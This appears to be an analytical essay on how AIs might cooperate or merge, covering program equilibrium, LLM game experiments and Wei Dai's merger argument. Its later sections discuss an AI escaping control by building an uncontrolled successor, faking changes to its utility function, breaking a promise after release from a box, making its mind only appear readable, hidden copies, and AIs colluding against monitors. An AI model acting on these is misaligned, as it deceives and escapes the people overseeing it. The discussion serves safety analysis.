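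### Program equilibrium

In 2012 cousin_it discovered by accident that academics were already studying the subject, and he listed three papers in his post *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"*. Moshe Tennenholtz had introduced the term program equilibrium in 2004. It means a set of submitted programs, each able to read the others, from which no player gains by switching to a different program. Lance Fortnow's 2009 paper contained a counterpart to Fallenstein's shared coin, and Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes had studied a wider class of self-referential contracts. LaVictoire had searched the literature at cousin_it's request but missed all three papers.

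The exact-copy program is older than any of these papers. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld credits it to Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988), neither of whom is on cousin_it's list. Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz had also characterised the payoffs that such programs can sustain, so the G_S result had academic precedents. Cousin_it knew of none for cooperation through Löb's theorem.

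LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues developed that idea in their 2014 paper, another version of which lists Mihaly Barasz as first author. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect. PrudentBot corrects this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof requires the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and a program that cooperates whenever it finds a proof would then cooperate with everyone.

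Oesterheld's 2019 program uses simulation instead of proofs. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but every level has a chance ε of ending the chain. If ε is 0.05, the chain lasts 20 levels on average. The last level cooperates, and each level above copies that move. The program sometimes cooperates with a defector. With the payoffs used here, a player who always defects against it expects 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1, compared with 2 for cooperating. Defecting has the higher expected payoff only when ε exceeds one half.

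Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell (2022) added a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, which is a weaker requirement than FairBot's. They also studied CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects. CupodBot defects against its own copy. If there is a proof that the copy defects, CupodBot finds it and defects, and since both run the same code, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

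Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when CupodBot meets FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues settled this for their proof system with a symmetry argument. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CupodBot, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

Two well-meaning AIs might choose different ways to cooperate and fail to recognise each other. Oesterheld proved that any two of FairBot, PrudentBot, the simulation program and the program based on implication cooperate with each other, and that each pair is an equilibrium. For example, if it is provable that the simulation program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates, and the simulation program copies it. By Löb's theorem, it follows that both cooperate. PrudentBot has to be relaxed slightly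 so that it tolerates an opponent that occasionally cooperates with a defector. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the four.

These programs weaken Dai's reason for his conjecture but don't refute the conjecture itself. At least in the Prisoner's Dilemma, AIs that read each other's code can get what a merger would give them without adopting a single algorithm.

### Too many equilibria

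Like the construction service, reading code doesn't rule out mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues enumerated the equilibria among eight programs, with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. They found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points of the full set, in three groups. In one group both players always cooperate, and in another both always defect. The third group is a single equilibrium in which the players randomise among three programs, cooperate with each other 11 times out of 18 and expect a payoff of 1.5 each.

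They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, except with a set of ten programs, where 97.5% did. This is encouraging for AIs that interact in large numbers over a long time, but two AIs making one permanent agreement have no population to learn from.

The Prisoner's Dilemma also makes coordination look easier than it is, because it has one obvious cooperative outcome to search for. If two AIs are dividing raw material, each program has to look for a proof that its opponent accepts a particular split. If one program requires 60% and the other requires an even split, neither finds its proof. Reading each other's code leaves open which efficient agreement to choose, just as merging does.

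All of these results assume that each program reads all of the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues proved that transparency achieves nothing if both players can always swap in a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent. If neither player randomises its choice of program, the only stable outcomes are then those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

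However, programs can cooperate with only partial information about each other. In one set of simulations, programs cooperated only if they assigned at least 80% probability to facing a program they would cooperate with. When a signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

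### Language models as players

In a 2013 tournament, programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma after receiving each other's source code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. In the paper's own game, players write their strategies in prose and a language model interprets them. This avoids failures caused by a stray space, but the model's interpretation offers no guarantee like the one FairBot gets from a proof.

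Language models can also write the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand strategic code. They showed the models 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' class names were hidden and 84% of the time when every name was scrambled.

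They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write Python programs that received each other's code and played ten matches of ten rounds each. After each match, the models received the opposing program and could rewrite their own. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat needs only the history of play, so the experiment provides little evidence about a single encounter, where programs have no history and would have to rely on reading each other's code.

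Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also gave the models different instructions and simulated which type would spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population told to avoid exploitation and one told to deceive where useful were both stable. In a game of collecting coins on a grid, models told only to maximise their score took over.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared other ways of supporting cooperation. Six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, played four social dilemmas in every combination and made more than 50,000 decisions. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. In the scores below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after a simulation in which more successful models become more common.

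| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| New partners, with their own recent record | 0.321 | not computed |
| New partners, with their past partners' records too | 0.227 | not computed |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Mediation comes closest to Dai's joint machine. Each player may delegate its move to a third party, which publishes its full plan in advance and acts according to who has delegated. A mediator that cooperates if both players delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone, serves the same function as the common program in Dai's construction-service game. The models also had to agree on a mediator, so each proposed one and they voted. As in Dai's game, universal defection remains an equilibrium.

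The resemblance is limited because the models gave up one move, not everything they owned, and didn't have to check the mediator's honesty, since the experimenters ran it. Tewolde also warns in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that a different way of choosing the mediator could change the ranking. *CoopEval* didn't test programs that read each other's code, so it can't show whether language models would find that easier or harder than delegating.

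Even with an honest mediator, some models did poorly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about trust, it was an equilibrium for everyone to delegate under 80–89% of the proposed mediators. The strongest models averaged about 0.87 under mediation across the four games, but GPT-4o averaged only 0.24. It sometimes recognised that delegating was its best move but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

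## AIs whose goals were learned in training

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numerical weights until it behaves roughly as they want, rather than by writing a utility function for it. Any goals the model acquires are somewhere in those weights. In his posts of 2008 and 2009, Dai assumed that an AI could find another AI's goal by inspecting its code, so the posts leave open whether trained AIs could merge.

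Dai returned to the merger in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, as one example of how AIs might coordinate much more easily than people. He concluded that AIs that can merge would have no use for the laws that might otherwise protect humans too. He also concluded that a corrigible AI, which lets humans shut it down or change it, would be less competitive because it couldn't merge with an AI that is not corrigible in the same way. Dai linked to the post in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, his November 2025 list of AI risk problems that he had tried to make clearer to others.

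### Would AIs that can merge keep the law?

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among robots to moving abroad. Someone moving for work wants capable neighbours who trade and keep the peace, and doesn't much care about their values. Humans will be more like retirees once robots far surpass them. They will have few skills to sell, so they will need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson thinks humans could live well if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans.

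The retirees are safe in this picture because the robots need the law to settle their own disputes. Dai replies that merged AIs have no such disputes. If he is right, trying to preserve legal institutions into the AI era would probably be futile.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* partly defends Hanson. It describes law as a commitment by a large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to win over a majority first, and each person they approach may report them. A successful robbery also sets a precedent, so the robbers have to worry that some of them will be next. These obstacles don't depend on human kindness, so they could restrain AIs.

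However, merging weakens both obstacles. AIs that can verify each other's intentions can recruit allies with less risk of betrayal, and once they merge into a single machine, none of them can be the next victim. The post concedes that an agent stronger than everyone else combined has nothing to fear from the law. It also warns against any obvious line at which the law might stop applying. The ability to merge could be such a line, which would leave humans without the law's protection.

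Dai's conclusion requires extensive merging. If a dozen separate AIs remain, they still need rules, though the rules may not cover humans. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the European powers fought each other constantly, yet divided up Africa with little fighting among themselves. A more hopeful argument is that AIs will get better at coordinating only gradually, so people will see power concentrating while they can still act. That may well be true, but Hanson's retirees need protection long after that period.

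### Can a corrigible AI merge?

Suppose AI C is corrigible and answers to a company, while AI N answers to nobody. Dai's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. C's corrigibility has to extend to any successor it builds. Otherwise C could escape human control by building an uncontrolled AI and giving it everything.
2. C can therefore join a merger only if the company can shut down or change the joint machine.
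3. N would have to hand all its resources to a machine that the company can stop or rewrite, and N's goal might then get nothing.
4. N refuses to build such a machine, and C refuses to build any other kind.
5. AIs like N merge with each other and avoid the costs of conflict, and C falls behind.

Dai wrote only that corrigibility would "seemingly" make the merger impossible, and step 4 doesn't follow immediately. The two AIs that dispute 100 units of raw material each expect 40 from a war and 50 from an even split. If the company has probability p of rewriting the joint machine and taking everything, N expects 50(1 − p) from merging, which is more than 40 as long as p is below 0.2. If N gets a share of 60 instead, it can accept any p below one third, and the company still gets at least the 40 it would expect from a war. So far, corrigibility only means that N may need a larger share to agree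 to the merger.

The value of p depends on what the company wants. The company gets 50 units if it respects an even split and 100 if it rewrites the machine, so N should expect a rewrite unless something prevents it. Secure joint construction was supposed to remove this temptation, but corrigibility reintroduces it.

The AIs could program the joint machine to return N's share to a fresh copy of N before any shutdown. This protects N if the company can only switch the machine off, but a company that can change the program can delete that instruction first. Dai's argument therefore holds for an AI that its overseers can change freely, but it is weaker for one that they can only shut down.

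The same problem comes up when two AIs are corrigible to different people, say Alice and Bob. If either person can rewrite the joint machine alone, whoever does so first takes full control of it. Changes could instead require both people's approval. Neither would then have as much control as they had over their own AI, but the machine would remain under human control.

The company might also prefer a guaranteed half of the resources to competing alone against merged rivals, and so let C build a machine that nobody can change. This seems a more realistic danger than a corrigible AI refusing every deal, because people under competitive pressure could give up their oversight voluntarily.

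How much a corrigible AI loses by not merging is also uncertain. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, June 2019) describes another way to cut coordination costs. Copies of one AI, all corrigible to the same person, can run a large part of an economy without merging or having explicit utility functions. Because the copies have the same values, they can tell each other the truth, so they don't miss good deals the way companies with secrets do.

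Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling but pointed out that large organisations have other problems. In his experience, the company's plan was so big and complicated that employees couldn't easily understand it, even when they shared its aims. He also worried that the copies would concentrate power in their overseers' hands, especially in a government that its people no longer controlled. The argument about copies narrows the corrigibility argument, because a corrigible AI can coordinate easily with its own copies and is at a disadvantage only when dealing with AIs that answer to someone else or to nobody.

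### Finding the goal in a neural network

A commenter on the 2019 post doubted that AIs would have explicit utility functions, because even an AI that behaves like a utility maximiser might have its utility function "somewhere within a neural network", in a form that is hard to write down. Dai replied that the AIs could merge their utility functions without writing them down. Each AI could isolate the part of its network that encodes its utility function, and the joint machine could optimise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. He added that the AIs would probably have to look inside the networks to bargain over the weights.

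Merging learned goals is harder than averaging two formulas. If one network rates outcomes from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 100, equal weights give the second a hundred times as much influence, so the AIs have to agree on a common scale. The part of each network that rates outcomes may also depend on how that network represents the world, in which case the joint machine would need to translate between the two representations. Finally, a network that learned to rate familiar outcomes may rate strange ones far too highly. An ordinary AI might never come across those outcomes, but a powerful optimiser could find them because it searches for whatever scores highest.

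There is some evidence that language models have something like a utility function that could be isolated. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to their answers. Larger models' choices fitted a single function better, and simple probes could predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the preferences models express can shift with small changes in how a question is presented. Even consistent answers would not be enough for a merger, which requires the function that guides the AI's actions, including in situations the questions didn't cover.

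*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested more directly whether an inspector can find a model's goal. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included examining the model's internals and searching its training data. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The result is encouraging for inspection, but a rival AI might not share its training data, and finding one planted objective is easier than ruling out all others.

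Dai also replied to the commenter that if some AIs couldn't separate their goals from the rest of their networks, AIs that could, and were nearly as intelligent, would merge and outcompete them. But this assumes that AIs with separable goals can be nearly as intelligent, which is part of what the commenter doubted. If Dai is right, this competition could also favour AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, because such goals are easier to isolate and combine than anything resembling human values.

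AIs without utility functions could also negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise. When a commenter suggested that parents do something similar by raising children, Dai answered that people hand over their resources as late as possible, while his AIs would do so as soon as they could. The AIs would not need to isolate anything to build such a successor, but they would still have to check that it has the compromise values. Armstrong's theorem about weighted sums is of little help here because it assumes that the AIs have utility functions.

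### Faked code and hidden copies

Other sceptics argue that an AI can always fake the source code it shows, and that more advanced AIs will be better at this. Secure joint construction avoids this problem for ordinary programs, since both AIs watch the new machine being built. If the new machine runs a neural network, they can watch every weight being loaded and still not know what it will try to do. They could train the network together from scratch, which would rule out secret training data, but training towards a goal doesn't guarantee that the network learns that goal.

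*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) opens with a story about a paperclip maximiser that fears its programmers will turn it off. To win their trust, it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips. It considers faking the change but decides it would probably get caught. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI will usually make such a change only if others can at least partly observe its utility function.

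Suppose a sincere change gets the AI half of what it originally wanted, while a faked one gets it everything if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The AI does better by faking whenever the chance of getting caught is below one half. Even the sincere AI in the story later searches itself for a hidden mechanism that might switch it back to its old goal. If an AI can't easily rule this out in its own code, another AI will find it even harder. The weaker party in a merger is most at risk, because the stronger one may be able to hide something in the design that its partner can't find.

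The commenter who doubted explicit utility functions also thought that software might break agreements more easily than people do. A person has only one body and can't easily hide from punishment, while a program can copy itself almost anywhere. Dai pointed to his more general argument that AI designers, or evolution, can explore many more kinds of minds than biological evolution could, and that some of those minds will be much better at coordinating than humans. That makes good coordinators likely to appear eventually, but they would still need a way to deal with a hidden copy. The copy's need for chips and electricity may be part of the answer. If the AIs can account for nearly all of the available hardware, a hidden copy can't do much with what is left.

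### Does cooperation win?

Dai's general argument assumes that competition favours AIs that coordinate well. Another commenter objected that evolution doesn't reliably favour cooperators, because an organism does even better if it benefits from others' cooperation without contributing, so selfish behaviour spreads. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual. The joint machine is such a mechanism, since it cooperates only if both AIs have joined.

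However, an AI can still benefit by staying out. If ten AIs are at war and nine of them merge, the tenth faces fewer wars and has given up nothing. The merged machine could threaten it or offer it a better deal, but the prospect of a better deal gives the tenth AI a reason to wait. Dai's mechanism prevents cheating among the AIs that join, but it doesn't get every AI to join.

Hanson was sceptical for another reason. He wrote that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly, because many other factors matter. Dai asked what those factors were but got no answer. In June 2019 he said Hanson's remark still left him somewhat uncertain. Shah's example of the overcomplicated company plan probably illustrates one of these factors. A merger doesn't remove it, because a very large joint machine also has to move information between its parts.

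Miller and colleagues argue that in an extremely competitive environment, an AI may have to keep trading away parts of its original goal to become a more attractive partner. Eventually the surviving AIs might have almost the same utility function, aimed mostly at survival. An AI could therefore survive through trades that were each better than elimination, yet keep little of its original goal.

### Who gains when AIs cooperate

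Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) that humans don't automatically benefit if AIs learn to cooperate with each other. He is responding to the hope that an AI with a sophisticated decision theory would leave humanity a few stars out of a general spirit of cooperation. A paperclip maximiser cooperates with a similar AI in the Prisoner's Dilemma because that gets it more paperclips. It defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will "cooperate" whatever the maximiser does. PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators for the same reason.

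Soares then supposes that a human has locked the paperclip maximiser in a box and offers to release it in exchange for half the universe. He expects the AI to hack its way out, but assumes for the sake of argument that it can't. The human examines the AI, estimates a 50% chance that it will keep its promise, and releases it because half the universe at those odds is worth a quarter in expectation. But an AI that plans to break its promise would look the same to this human and would also be released. It would then get the whole universe instead of half, so the AI has no reason to keep its promise.

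Honesty is worthwhile for the AI only if the human can tell an honest AI from a dishonest one. The AI has an incentive to make its mind readable, but a stronger one to make it only look readable. It could even make part of its mind readable to a superintelligence but not to humans, so that it can cooperate with the superintelligence while defecting against the humans. Soares thinks that people who could detect such deception could probably build an AI that shares their values, and so wouldn't need the bargain.

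This is a strong argument against relying on the AIs' goodwill, but it applies only to humans who negotiate for themselves. An AI that really represents human interests could inspect the others and take part in a merger, and the joint machine would then give those interests some weight. Easy coordination would benefit humans, because their AI wouldn't have to fight for its share. But they would need to have such an AI before the negotiations start.

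Developers may also have reason to train AIs to negotiate with each other. If the leading AI is mostly on humanity's side but fears that a rival will soon overtake it, it might strike first, even though it isn't sure of winning a war. Billions of people could die in a conflict between two AIs that both cared about them to some extent. Developers could make this less likely by training AIs on examples of AIs that compromise or merge, in place of the usual stories in which the next AI is always an enemy.

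The benefit is limited to that fairly narrow situation. An AI confident of winning has little reason to negotiate, and an AI that doesn't care about people may negotiate a peace that leaves them out. Training AIs to cooperate could also help them collude when developers use one AI to monitor another. Ideally, AIs would compromise with rivals and still report each other's deception to humans, but it is unclear how to train them to do one without weakening the other.
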